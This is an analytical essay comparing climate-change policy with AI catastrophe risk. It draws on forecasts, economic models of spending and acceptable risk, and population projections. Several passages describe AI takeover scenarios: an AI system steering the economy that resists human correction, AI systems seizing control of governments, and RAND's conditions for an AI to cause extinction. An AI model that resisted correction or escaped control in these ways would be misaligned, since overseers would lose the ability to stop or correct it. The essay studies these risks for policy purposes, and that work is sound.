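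The two kinds of irreversibility also last for different lengths of time. Wind turbines and solar panels wear out after a few decades, so a government can change course when they need replacing. Carbon dioxide emitted during the same decades will still be warming the planet long afterwards. Waiting can also lead to sunk spending, because a country that delays may build coal and gas plants that it later has to close early.

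Learning can also be slow. Pindyck notes that uncertainty about climate sensitivity grew between the IPCC reports of 2007 and 2014. The 2021 report then narrowed the likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. A government that held off acting until that improvement would have waited seven years and still faced a wide range of possible warming.

### Paying to avoid the worst outcomes

Uncertainty gives abatement value as insurance. Pindyck shows this with a damage function in which each extra degree of warming does more harm than the last. The average warming in this table is always 2°C.

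| Possible warming | Loss if that warming happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C for certain | 4% | 4% |
| 4°C with a 50% chance, otherwise none | 14% | 7% |
| 8°C with a 25% chance, otherwise none | 40% | 10% |

Society should be willing to give up to 6% of output to replace the last gamble with a certain 2°C of warming. It should give up even more if it dislikes risk, because losing 40% of income is then more than ten times as bad as losing 4%. Pindyck expects the insurance value to be large but can't calculate it without knowing the damages and their probabilities.

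Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2024), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, model this insurance more fully. Their decision-maker chooses how much to abate at several dates between 2020 and 2250 and gradually learns how fragile the economy is to warming. In the worst cases, warming destroys about half of world output or more. The best policy is to cut emissions sharply at the start to rule out those futures. The carbon price starts high and falls as technology makes abatement cheaper, whereas in DICE it starts low and rises.

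At a discount rate of 2%, the best policy keeps expected warming in 2100 to about 1.5°C. Expected warming is just under 2°C at a rate of 2.5% and above 2°C at 3%. Bauer and his colleagues conclude that warming stays below 2°C in all cases, but this does not match their results for 3%. When they exclude abatement measures that supposedly save money, expected warming at 2% rises to about 1.7°C, so the result still holds under more pessimistic cost assumptions.

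The model used by Bauer and colleagues supports early abatement. When they varied its assumptions, the discount rate had the largest effect on carbon prices before 2100, and risk aversion had very little effect, less than the abstract might suggest. Expecting faster growth from AI could therefore weaken the case for early abatement by raising the discount rate, although climate change could also do more damage in a larger economy.

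The paper also identifies two technologies that could change its conclusions. A breakthrough in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air would let later generations undo more of the warming. Solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, could do the same. Either would raise q. But geoengineering only masks the warming, so temperatures would rise quickly if a society relied on it while carbon accumulated and then stopped suddenly because of a war.

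In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that climate policy should give extra weight to worse outcomes while still giving some weight to better ones. She offers this as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which can justify precautions regardless of their cost. In the worked example, giving the 10% damage a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half raises the benefit of abatement from 6% to 7.3%.

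Giving extra weight to bad outcomes can, however, favour spending on AI safety rather than abatement. If the worst outcome is extinction caused by AI, the extra weight goes to a future in which abatement achieves nothing. Which policy the extra weight favours depends on which catastrophe is worse and on what the spending could do about it.

Perhaps nobody can put defensible numbers on p and q. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* examines situations in which people can describe the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and notes that some people see catastrophe from AI or climate change this way. One response is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. If extinction is excluded, abatement costs 2% in every future of the worked example, whereas doing nothing can cost 10%, so this rule favors abatement. If extinction is possible, both choices have the same worst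 case, so the rule favors neither.

Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. A government that abates unnecessarily regrets spending 2%, while one that wrongly does nothing regrets losing a net 8%. This rule also favours abatement, and it still works if extinction is possible, provided that abatement doesn't affect the chance of extinction. Its weakness is that it ignores how likely each outcome is. A government can usually do better by judging whether pq is plausibly above two-thirds, which requires much less than an exact forecast.

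### Precautions that pay either way

In *Beneficial Precaution*, the legal scholar Edward Rubin (2020) proposes that when technical experts disagree about a possible catastrophe, governments should choose measures that would reduce the harm if it happened, and would bring immediate benefits, or do only minor harm, if it didn't. He thinks governments should have done this during the decades when specialists disagreed about climate change, by supporting renewable energy, public transport and intelligent buildings.

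For the same reason, he recommends preparing for a singularity, which he defines as the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. He fears that it would leave much of the workforce unemployable and that the resulting disruption would destroy democracy. He proposes retraining unemployed people for service jobs, giving more money to the arts, and educating people for leisure as well as work.

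In the worked example, if the immediate benefits of cleaner air and lower fuel bills offset half of the 2% cost of abatement, abatement is worthwhile as long as pq is below 83%. If they offset all of it, abatement is worthwhile whatever the chance of a singularity.

Rubin's approach is a good way to choose where to start, but the measures that meet his test may be too small for the problem. Cutting the last tonnes of emissions from cement or aviation could be worthwhile for the climate without bringing any other benefit. Some of his preparations for AI are also less robust than they seem. Training people for service jobs helps only while machines can't do those jobs, although people would enjoy better-funded arts in any case.

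Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, look to climate policy for lessons about AI. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Resources* magazine, takes one lesson from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that even a small chance of climate catastrophe can justify strong policy. The article applies this to AI, where the harm could also be global and irreversible but might come within years instead of decades.

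The comparison is useful, but how much to spend on preventing an unlikely disaster depends on the policy's cost and how far it lowers the chance of disaster, as well as on the chance itself. Pindyck showed in earlier work that even a high chance of extreme warming need not imply a high value for abatement. Governments know roughly how a tonne of abatement affects the climate, but they have much less evidence on how a given AI rule would affect the chance of catastrophe.

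The difference in speed also affects the value of waiting. A government that waits ten years to learn more about AI risk might then be too late to act. Resources therefore recommends starting on AI safeguards at once, along with wage insurance and job training for workers whom AI displaces. Wage insurance and job training would also help workers who lose their jobs for other reasons, so they largely meet Rubin's test.

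### Sorting long-run policies

A policy is robust if it is worth its cost whether or not a singularity comes, and dependent if it is worth having either way but its best size or design depends on whether one comes. Other policies are worth their cost only if there is no singularity. Many large projects have parts that fall into different groups.

| Policy | Group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clean power and electricity grids | Robust | They reduce pollution now, and AI itself needs electricity |
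| Sea walls against floods in the next few decades | Robust | Much of the benefit comes early |
| Extra height for seas a century from now | Useful mainly without a singularity | A much richer society could add it later |
| Pension promises | Dependent | AI could change wages, tax revenue, investment returns and lifespans |
| Safe storage of existing nuclear waste | Robust | The waste is dangerous now |
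| Deep burial for many thousands of years | Useful mainly without a singularity | Better technology might deal with the waste |

The case for clean power becomes stronger if AI grows quickly. *Power Couple?* models a loop in which climate damage increases demand for AI that helps people adapt, which increases demand for computing and the electricity to run it. Unless the extra electricity is carbon-free, this adaptation adds to the warming.

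The timing of AI's emissions also strengthens the case for acting now. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget* introduces a study of AI's "carbon debt". Building and running data centres causes emissions now, while any savings from AI may come later, so AI can increase the pressure on the climate for years even if it eventually cuts emissions. The researchers recommend expanding the supply of clean electricity faster and improving energy efficiency.

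A solar farm that pays for itself in ten years is a safer investment than a reactor that needs forty, because a better technology could make the reactor uncompetitive before it has recovered its cost. The reactor may still be worth building for its steady output, but its owners should account for this risk.

A city that already floods in storms needs a sea wall before anyone knows whether a singularity is coming, but it has less reason to build the wall high enough now for the sea level of 2120. Suppose the extra height would cost $60 million today or $90 million in 25 years. At a 3% discount rate, the present value of building it later is $43 million. If there is also a 30% chance that some new technology will spare the city this expense, the expected cost falls to $30 million.

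Waiting was already cheaper without AI, so the possibility of a singularity only adds to an ordinary reason to build in stages. The city still has to lay foundations strong enough for a higher wall and keep the land beside it free. This costs money now but keeps the later work from becoming far more expensive.

A singularity could make pensions easier or harder to fund. In Nordhaus's simulation, labour's share of income almost disappears but wages still rise, so payroll taxes could pay the pensions governments have promised in today's terms. If machines pushed wages down instead, payroll revenue would fall even as the economy grew. Longer lives would add to the cost in either case.

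A pension fund should be especially careful about assuming high returns from AI. To pay $1,000 in forty years, it needs $307 today if it earns 3% a year but only $22 if it earns 10%. A fund that saved $22 and then earned 3% would have $72 when the payment was due. Saving too much is a far smaller mistake, because pensioners or taxpayers can use the surplus.

Governments can also prepare for a possible fall in labour income. Resources suggests that the United States tax AI companies' computing output or capital gains and put some of the money into a permanent fund, as Norway and Alaska have done with oil revenue. The fund would receive the most money when AI was most profitable, which is also when payroll tax revenue might be falling. If the profits never came, the government would have lost little by creating the fund, although it should not promise pensions that depend on those profits.

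Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Countries need safe containers and guarded stores for it now, whatever they expect from AI. Deep burial is meant to protect people long after those stores have failed. A singularity might make burial unnecessary, either by producing much better ways of treating waste or by killing everyone.

Burying the waste could be extremely valuable if a catastrophe left survivors who lacked the skill to guard a surface store, or even to recognise the danger. A site that stays safe without maintenance would protect them even if the future machines that other plans rely on were never built. A country could therefore build the site but keep the waste retrievable for some decades, so that it could later either seal the site or use new technology to deal with the waste.

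### AI in official projections

The main long-run scenarios used in IPCC reports do not include a singularity. They describe paths of social and economic development that vary in how hard it is to cut emissions and to adapt. The path with the fastest growth assumes heavy use of fossil fuels, not a breakthrough in AI. DICE-AI does include AI, but it is an academic model and stops well short of a singularity.

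This omission matters less for robust policies, such as building a clean electricity grid, than for dependent ones. A finance ministry could test its pension plans against at least two AI scenarios, one in which output and wages both rise quickly and one in which output rises but wages fall. Averaging the two might show healthy public finances and hide the case in which the pension system runs out of money.

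## Risk estimates: sudden population loss from technology and from climate change

A singularity that killed most of humanity would make nearly all long-run spending pointless, including spending on the climate. There are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of that, but most forecasters who have given numbers think AI is much more likely than climate change to cause a sudden collapse in population. The gap is much smaller if deaths spread over a longer period are also counted.

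### Metaculus's Ragnarök questions

Metaculus runs a set of linked questions named after Ragnarök. The first, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), asks whether the population will fall by that much within any five years. Other questions ask what the cause will be if this happens, and whether a fall from that cause will reach 95%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimated chance of near-extinction from each cause.

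In August 2025, 398 forecasters put the chance of a 10% fall in the world population at 35%. In June 2026, 468 forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if such a fall occurred. That month, Metaculus forecasters also gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. The table compares the latest values with those of autumn 2024.

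| | Autumn 2024 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Population falls at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 30% | 35% (August 2025) |
| If so, AI is the cause | 35% | 25% (June 2026) |
| An AI catastrophe reaches 95% | 65% | 30% (June 2026) |
| **AI: fall of at least 10%** | **10.5%** | **8.8%** |
| **AI: fall of at least 95%** | **6.8%** | **2.6%** |
| If so, climate change or geoengineering is the cause | 5% | 10% (2025) |
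| A climate catastrophe reaches 95% | 1% | 1% (2025) |
| **Climate: fall of at least 10%** | **1.5%** | **3.5%** |
| **Climate: fall of at least 95%** | **0.015%** | **0.035%** |

On the latest estimates, AI is 2.5 times as likely as climate change to cause a 10% fall in population and 75 times as likely to cause a 95% fall. In autumn 2024, the ratio for a 95% fall was about 450. It dropped mostly because Metaculus forecasters more than halved their estimate for the severity of an AI catastrophe, which had been 65%. AI systems became far more capable over the same period, so the forecast does not simply track their capabilities.

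The climate figures include geoengineering as well as warming, because the question counts them as one cause. In Metaculus' *Will large scale solar radiation management be used* (2020), 47 forecasters gave a 45% chance that people would use solar geoengineering on a large scale this century. Some of the 10% may therefore reflect fear of this technology rather than of warming, but the answers don't show how much.

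The forecasters were also split. In January 2025, the median answer to Tamay's question on climate change as the cause was 9%, but the mean was 21.5%, because a minority gave very high figures. On Tamay's question about whether a climate catastrophe would reach a 95% population loss, the median was 1% and the mean 6.6%. Using the means instead of the medians would raise the estimated chance of near-extinction from climate change from 0.035% to about 0.5%.

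The answers for the separate causes add up to more than 100%. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave nuclear war 26%. In December they gave biotechnology 27%, other risks 20.6% and nanotechnology 3%. Adding the latest figures for AI and climate change brings the total to about 112%, even without natural pandemics, which have a separate question. More than one catastrophe could happen before 2100, so a total above 100% is not strictly an error, but the more likely explanation is that different people answered each question. Scaling the answers down to 100% would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 8.8% to 7.8% and would not change how it compares with climate change.

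A separate question shows the same looseness. In January 2025, 1,285 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* gave a 1% chance. A few months earlier, the linked questions had implied a 6.8% chance that AI alone would cause a 95% fall in population. Such a fall would leave more than 400 million people alive, so both forecasts could be right, but only if no more than about one in seven of these AI catastrophes killed everyone. People who fear AI usually think extinction would be more likely than that in such a catastrophe.

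Forecasters also have little to gain from accuracy here. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) repeats a warning that Metaculus may be too optimistic, because points are worthless to someone who correctly predicts extinction. This probably matters less than it seems, since hardly any of today's forecasters will be alive to collect points in 2100 either way. A greater weakness is that no forecaster will get feedback on these questions in time to improve.

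### Ord, the 2022 tournament and later estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. He gave AI one in ten, engineered pandemics one in thirty, and climate change and nuclear war one in a thousand each. Ord counts a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, as well as extinction, so his figures are not directly comparable with a count of deaths. Growiec and Prettner describe his total more narrowly, as the probability of extinction by 2100. Ord offered the figures as his own judgements of rough orders of magnitude.

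The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more structured method in 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute paid participants partly for persuading others. After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed widely about AI.

| Estimate | Outcome | AI | Climate change |
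|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, latest values | At least 10% die within five years, by 2100 | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| Tournament, AI experts | At least 10% die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | not asked |
| Tournament, superforecasters | At least 10% die within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | not asked |
| Metaculus, latest values | At least 95% die, by 2100 | 2.6% | 0.035% |
| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | not asked |
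| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | not asked |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 0.1% |

AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity was almost six times the superforecasters' estimate, and their estimate of the chance that it causes extinction was about eight times as high. Either group could plausibly be more reliable. Superforecasters have good records, but on questions that resolve within a year or two. AI experts know the technology, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to study its risks.

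Events since then don't settle which group's risk estimates are better. Both groups gave AI too low a chance of winning a mathematics Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and the superforecasters' estimate was the lower of the two. But underestimating how fast AI improves doesn't show that they also underestimated how likely it is to kill people. When the institute later checked the short-term questions, it found little connection between participants' accuracy and how much long-run risk they expected.

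AI researchers outside the tournament gave estimates closer to those of its experts. The growth economist Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the mean was above 10%. Growiec and Prettner cite a Metaculus-based estimate from March 2026 that puts the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points from AI. That is close to the 2.6% from the Ragnarök questions, but it comes largely from the same community.

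Well-known individuals disagree far more than the groups do. Growiec and Prettner list Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%, Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Yann LeCun below 0.01%. These estimates differ partly because some cover only extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Axios adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. That is true of precise odds, but planners still have to assume some probability, and leaving AI out amounts to assuming zero.

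### Slow deaths that the threshold misses

Climate change could kill a very large number of people without coming near the threshold of 800 million deaths in five years. In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), Daniel Bressler added deaths from heat and cold to the DICE climate-economy model. If the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, he projects about 83 million extra deaths between 2020 and 2100. The yearly number rises to about 4.6 million by the end of the century, or 23 million over five years, which is about a quarter of 1% of a population of ten billion.

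Ten times as many deaths would come to 830 million over the century, about as many as the threshold requires, but they would be too spread out to meet it. Even at the peak, only about 2% of the population would die from climate change in any five years. A forecaster could therefore expect climate change to be one of the worst disasters in history and still correctly answer 0% to the Ragnarök question.

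Expected deaths give a fairer comparison. The totals below use the latest Metaculus values and Bressler's projection, and assume that every sudden catastrophe kills only the minimum needed to count, which is 830 million people for a 10% fall in population and 7.9 billion for a 95% fall.

| | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from sudden catastrophes | 260 million | 32 million |
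| Deaths from gradual warming | none | 83 million |
| Total | 260 million | 115 million |

AI's lead shrinks from a factor of 75 to little more than two, because most of the climate deaths are now the slow ones that the Metaculus questions leave out. The comparison depends heavily on the assumed warming. Bressler projects only about 9 million deaths if governments limit warming to 2.4°C, which would make AI's total about six times as high as climate change's. The comparison also treats all deaths alike, although heat mostly kills old people and a global catastrophe would kill people of every age. Someone who cares about all the generations that extinction would prevent would put AI much further ahead.

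The evidence behind the two columns also differs. Bressler worked from observed death rates in hot and cold weather, though he extrapolated to higher temperatures and left out storms, famine, disease and war. For AI there are no comparable deaths to count. Almost all of the AI total comes from multiplying a 2.6% chance by nearly everyone alive. That percentage is a judgement, and halving it would remove about 100 million expected deaths, which would change the comparison more than any plausible revision of the heat studies.

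Some disasters would also be hard to attribute to technology or climate change alone. If crop failures caused by warming led to a nuclear war, forecasters would probably count it as a nuclear catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner describe another such case, in which an AI system in charge of the economy produces growth so fast that it causes severe climate change, then resists people's attempts to correct it.

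### Whether extreme warming could end civilisation

Luke Kemp and his co-authors argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have neglected the worst climate outcomes. They found that IPCC reports discuss warming of 3°C or more much less often than its probability justifies. They are less concerned about heat alone than about famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease occurring together, because each makes societies less able to cope with the others. They estimated that by 2070, if emissions are high and the population grows rapidly, about two billion people could live in places with average yearly temperatures above 29°C, compared with about 30 million today.

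This is a good argument for doing the research, but it does not give a probability, because a neglected risk may turn out to be small once people study it. Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that climate research already relies too heavily on implausibly high emissions scenarios. Both complaints can be true, because many studies use very high emissions scenarios without examining how societies would break down under the resulting warming.

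John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) examined ways climate change could end civilisation and found them unlikely. He argued that cheaper clean energy had made the highest emissions scenarios improbable and that farming would still be possible in a much warmer world. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe through indirect effects, such as war, at around 1 in 100,000 and found it hard to reach an estimate above 1 in 1,000. Ord's estimate is at the top of that range.

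Food is the best test of the disagreement. People who share Halstead's view point to studies in which 5°C of warming would cut yields of major crops by up to about 20%, while better farming could raise yields by 25% to 150% by 2050. Even with the full 20% loss, farmers would produce between the same amount as now and twice as much, though there would be more people to feed. Neither extreme looks like the end of civilisation, but the lower one leaves little margin for several bad harvests in a row, which is the situation that worries Kemp and his co-authors. Average yields also don't show whether exporting countries would keep selling food during a shortage.

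Superforecasters working for the forecasting company Good Judgment (2022) broke the question into smaller ones. They first predicted outcomes such as emissions, cereal yields, food prices and deaths from storms and floods, then discussed extinction. Ten specialists reviewed their first answers halfway through. By 2030 or 2040, anyone can check whether the earlier steps were going as forecast, though this doesn't make the final estimate verifiable.

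### Whether AI could kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy institute, made a comparable attempt for AI. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate damage to the climate, and concluded that it would be extremely hard for an AI system to cause human extinction by any of these means, though they could not rule it out. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. An AI system would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, avoid being stopped and keep running without human help.

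*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article about the study, reports that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to its RAND author than AI doom. But the study is much less reassuring about a 10% fall in population than about extinction, because a catastrophe could kill a billion people without meeting any of the conditions for killing everyone. In the Metaculus calculation, RAND's argument applies mainly to the 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, reduces the population by at least 95%. Cutting that to 15% would halve the chance of near-extinction to 1.3%, but the chance of some kind of AI catastrophe would still be 8.8%.

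Critics of the study say it concentrates on the wrong step. They argue that AI systems that had already taken control of governments and economies would not need a single decisive attack, because nobody could stop them and they would have unlimited time. This is a fair criticism of treating the study as an overall estimate of AI risk. But it depends on people completely and permanently losing control at an earlier stage, and the evidence about that stage is no better.

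### How much spending a risk would justify

Jones uses the value that governments place on a life to calculate how much would be worth spending to avoid a given risk of extinction. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones counts only people alive today, so he needs no assumption about future generations.

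A willingness to pay that much is not a reason to spend it unless the spending works. In his model, the best share of output to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

Here η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. (This η is unrelated to the one in Ramsey's formula.) With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the result is 1.8% of output. His full model gives much larger figures. Its standard version assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it.

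| Assumption | Best spending, share of output each year |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. This happens when the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. By his approximation, the best amount would fall to zero if spending were only a fifth as effective as he assumes in his standard case.

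In the model, whether spending is worthwhile depends on whether one uses the experts' or the superforecasters' risk estimate. In the standard version, spending is worthwhile only if the ten-year risk is above about 0.25%. The experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, comes to about 0.4% a decade, and optimal spending is then roughly 5% of output. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance comes to 0.05% a decade, and optimal spending is zero.

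That zero results partly from the chosen equation, in which the first million dollars is hardly more effective than the next. In practice, a government would fund the most promising research first, and that could be worth paying for even if the superforecasters' estimate is right. At the other extreme, nobody knows whether the world could usefully spend several per cent of output on AI safety. There are too few trained people to use that much money quickly, and nobody has measured how much a given amount of research lowers the risk.

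Jones compares his figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits the comparison is limited, since few people think 4% was the ideal amount. In January 2026 he told Stanford GSB (2026) he couldn't name the right figure for AI, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His model supports this more modest claim much better than the 15.8% estimate.

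Jones notes that the same method could apply to climate change. Metaculus puts the chance of near-extinction from climate change at 0.035%. Spread over the rest of the century, that risk alone would not justify any spending under the model. The case for cutting emissions depends instead on ordinary damage and gradual deaths, which are much more certain, and on the catastrophes short of extinction that Kemp and his co-authors want people to study.

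### How much risk would be worth taking

Growiec and Prettner ask what chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. They break the probability of doom into four steps: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃) and, if they don't, that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄). The probability of doom is

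p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who puts every step at 50% gets a total of 19%. Someone who is certain that such AI will come, but gives it a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of bad goals and a 50% chance of going wrong later, gets a similar total of 20%. The first person should care most about whether the technology arrives, and the second about keeping people in charge. No one has yet asked experts for the four numbers separately, so Growiec and Prettner chose their own to match totals given by well-known people.

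They then compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year without such AI with one that grows at 30% but may end at once. At a discount rate of 3%, the acceptable risk depends almost entirely on θ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value and plays the same role as η in Ramsey's formula. The second column gives their results, and the third repeats the calculation with a different assumption about how far above subsistence people are today.

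| θ | Acceptable risk, published | Acceptable risk if people consume 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

(The paper's text gives 0.0028% for the third row, but its table shows 0.28%.) When θ is above 1, no amount of income can raise a person's wellbeing beyond a fixed ceiling, so faster growth can bring only limited benefit. Growiec and Prettner think values above 1 are more realistic and conclude that people should accept almost no risk.

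That conclusion is much less firm than it looks. Life in the model has no value when consumption falls to subsistence, and the published results match a world in which people now consume about 47,000 times that much, which looks like a figure in dollars a year rather than a multiple of subsistence. With that figure and a θ of 1.5, people already enjoy 99.5% of the wellbeing that any income could give them, so they have almost nothing to gain from AI. At 50 times subsistence they enjoy 86%, and the acceptable risk rises about thirtyfold, from 0.28% to about 9%. The lower value is below nearly all of the forecasts for AI, and the higher one is above many of them.

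The calculation also leaves out gains in lifespan, which could matter more than gains in income. Jones found in earlier work that if AI lowered death rates from disease, fairly large risks could be worth taking. However, Growiec and Prettner consider only the risk of AI escaping human control, and people could also deliberately use AI to kill.

Governments could also wait while researchers make the technology safer, an option the comparison leaves out. With a θ of 1.5 and consumption at 50 times subsistence, a ten-year delay is about as bad as a 2.8% chance of immediate extinction. Waiting would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about three percentage points, for example from 5% to 2%. With Growiec and Prettner's own numbers, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

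## Population projections: falling birth rates compared with warming

World population will probably start to shrink this century without any catastrophe, because parents are having fewer children. The United Nations' latest projection, *World Population Prospects 2024*, has population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. Its figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than the one projected a decade earlier. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% ten years before. Budget cuts have delayed the next edition until 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*.

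The United Nations' population projection may well be too high. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. In recent data for 37 countries, they found about 1.65 million fewer births than the United Nations had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. They expect the world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. That is close to the United Nations' low-birth scenario, in which the population reaches 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100 (Wood Mackenzie, *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak*, 2026).

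AEI's *the global fertility crisis is worse than you think* explains that the gap exists partly because the United Nations expects birth rates to recover somewhat in countries whose populations have already peaked. The UN's past record is good. In 1984 it predicted when the world's population would reach eight billion to within a few months. But that forecast looked less than forty years ahead, and many of the future parents were already alive. A forecast for 2100 depends much more on the choices of people who have not yet been born.

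Even a sharp fall in births takes decades to shrink a population, because large generations of young people have yet to grow up and have children. Birth rates are already at or below replacement level in 121 countries and territories, home to more than 70% of humanity. Yet 58 of them will have more people in 2050 than now, according to Population Reference Bureau figures cited in BAQ.KZ's Kazakh news report *Әлем қартайып бара ма?*.

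### How a shortage of births compounds

About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need about 205 births to have 100 daughters, plus a few more to allow for girls who die young. This gives the usual replacement figure of 2.1 births per woman. The figure is higher where more children die. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it nearer 2.20 for the world as a whole, which is about the number of births women now have, so they think humanity has probably just fallen below replacement.

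If women have f births each, every generation is f/2.1 times as large as the one before. After k generations, a population that started at N₀ has shrunk to

N₀ × (f/2.1)^k

The decline is therefore exponential. The table starts from 10.3 billion people in 2085 and uses thirty-year generations. Most of the regional comparisons come from *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears's chapter on depopulation and the long-term future.

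| Births per woman | Similar to | Yearly decline | Years to halve | People in 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 0.5% | 135 | 3.4 billion |
| 1.66 | United States | 0.8% | 88 | 1.9 billion |
| 1.5 | Europe | 1.1% | 62 | 920 million |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 1.8% | 37 | 190 million |
| 1.1 | China (slightly lower) | 2.1% | 32 | 100 million |

A real decline would start more slowly than this, since smaller generations take decades to replace larger ones.

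### Kak's forecast of 100 million people

Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, has warned that AI could leave only 100 million people on Earth by 2300 or 2380, according to NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns*. He thinks machines will do nearly all human work and people will be reluctant to have children destined for unemployment. He attributed the number to unnamed demographers and added that he was not saying present trends would continue.

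To reach 100 million by 2300, the population would have to fall by about 2.1% a year from its peak in the 2080s. Women worldwide would have to average roughly 1.1 births for more than two centuries. Only about a fifth of people now live in countries where women average 1.2 births or fewer, and African women averaged 4.0 in 2023. Even if the population peaked earlier and lower, at 9 billion in 2056, the average would still have to be about 1.2. Reaching 100 million by 2380 instead would require an average of about 1.3, which is easier to imagine but still below the present European average.

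Kak's forecast is therefore arithmetically possible but very unlikely, and the arithmetic doesn't involve AI. As evidence, he cites falling populations in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, where birth rates dropped long before any machine could do office work.

### Whether technology lowers birth rates

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick looked for a common pattern in birth rates across 236 countries since 1950. According to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the part of the trend that countries share peaked in 1978. Separate national trends now drive the fall, and 219 of them are downward. Births have dropped most in poor and middle-income countries and among women with less money and schooling, groups whose jobs are not the ones most obviously at risk from language models.

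None of the usual explanations, such as income, housing, childcare, women's education and the move to cities, fits this pattern. The two economists suggest "modernity itself", which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Modernity covers so much that the idea is hard to test. But they usefully point out that a few women having one fewer child can lower the average substantially, because children come in whole numbers. Suppose that of nine women, one has no children, two have one, five have two and one has three, for an average of 1.67. If three of the mothers each stop one child earlier, the average drops to 1.33.

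The economist Tyler Cowen attributes the 1978 peak to birth control, and the delay to access being harder in practice than many accounts suggest. Contraception lets people have the number of children they want, but it does not explain why they want fewer. Grant Miller studied the haphazard spread of family-planning clinics in Colombia and concluded in 2010 that they explained only about a tenth of the country's fall in births.

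Phones are a more recently proposed cause of falling birth rates. The social scientist Alice Evans blames a "relationship recession", in which people move their lives online and fewer of them form couples. This could explain why births have suddenly dropped in places as different as Thailand, Chile and Delhi. Demographers don't yet agree on the cause, though. Birth rates had been falling for decades before smartphones existed, so phones can explain at most why the fall has recently sped up.

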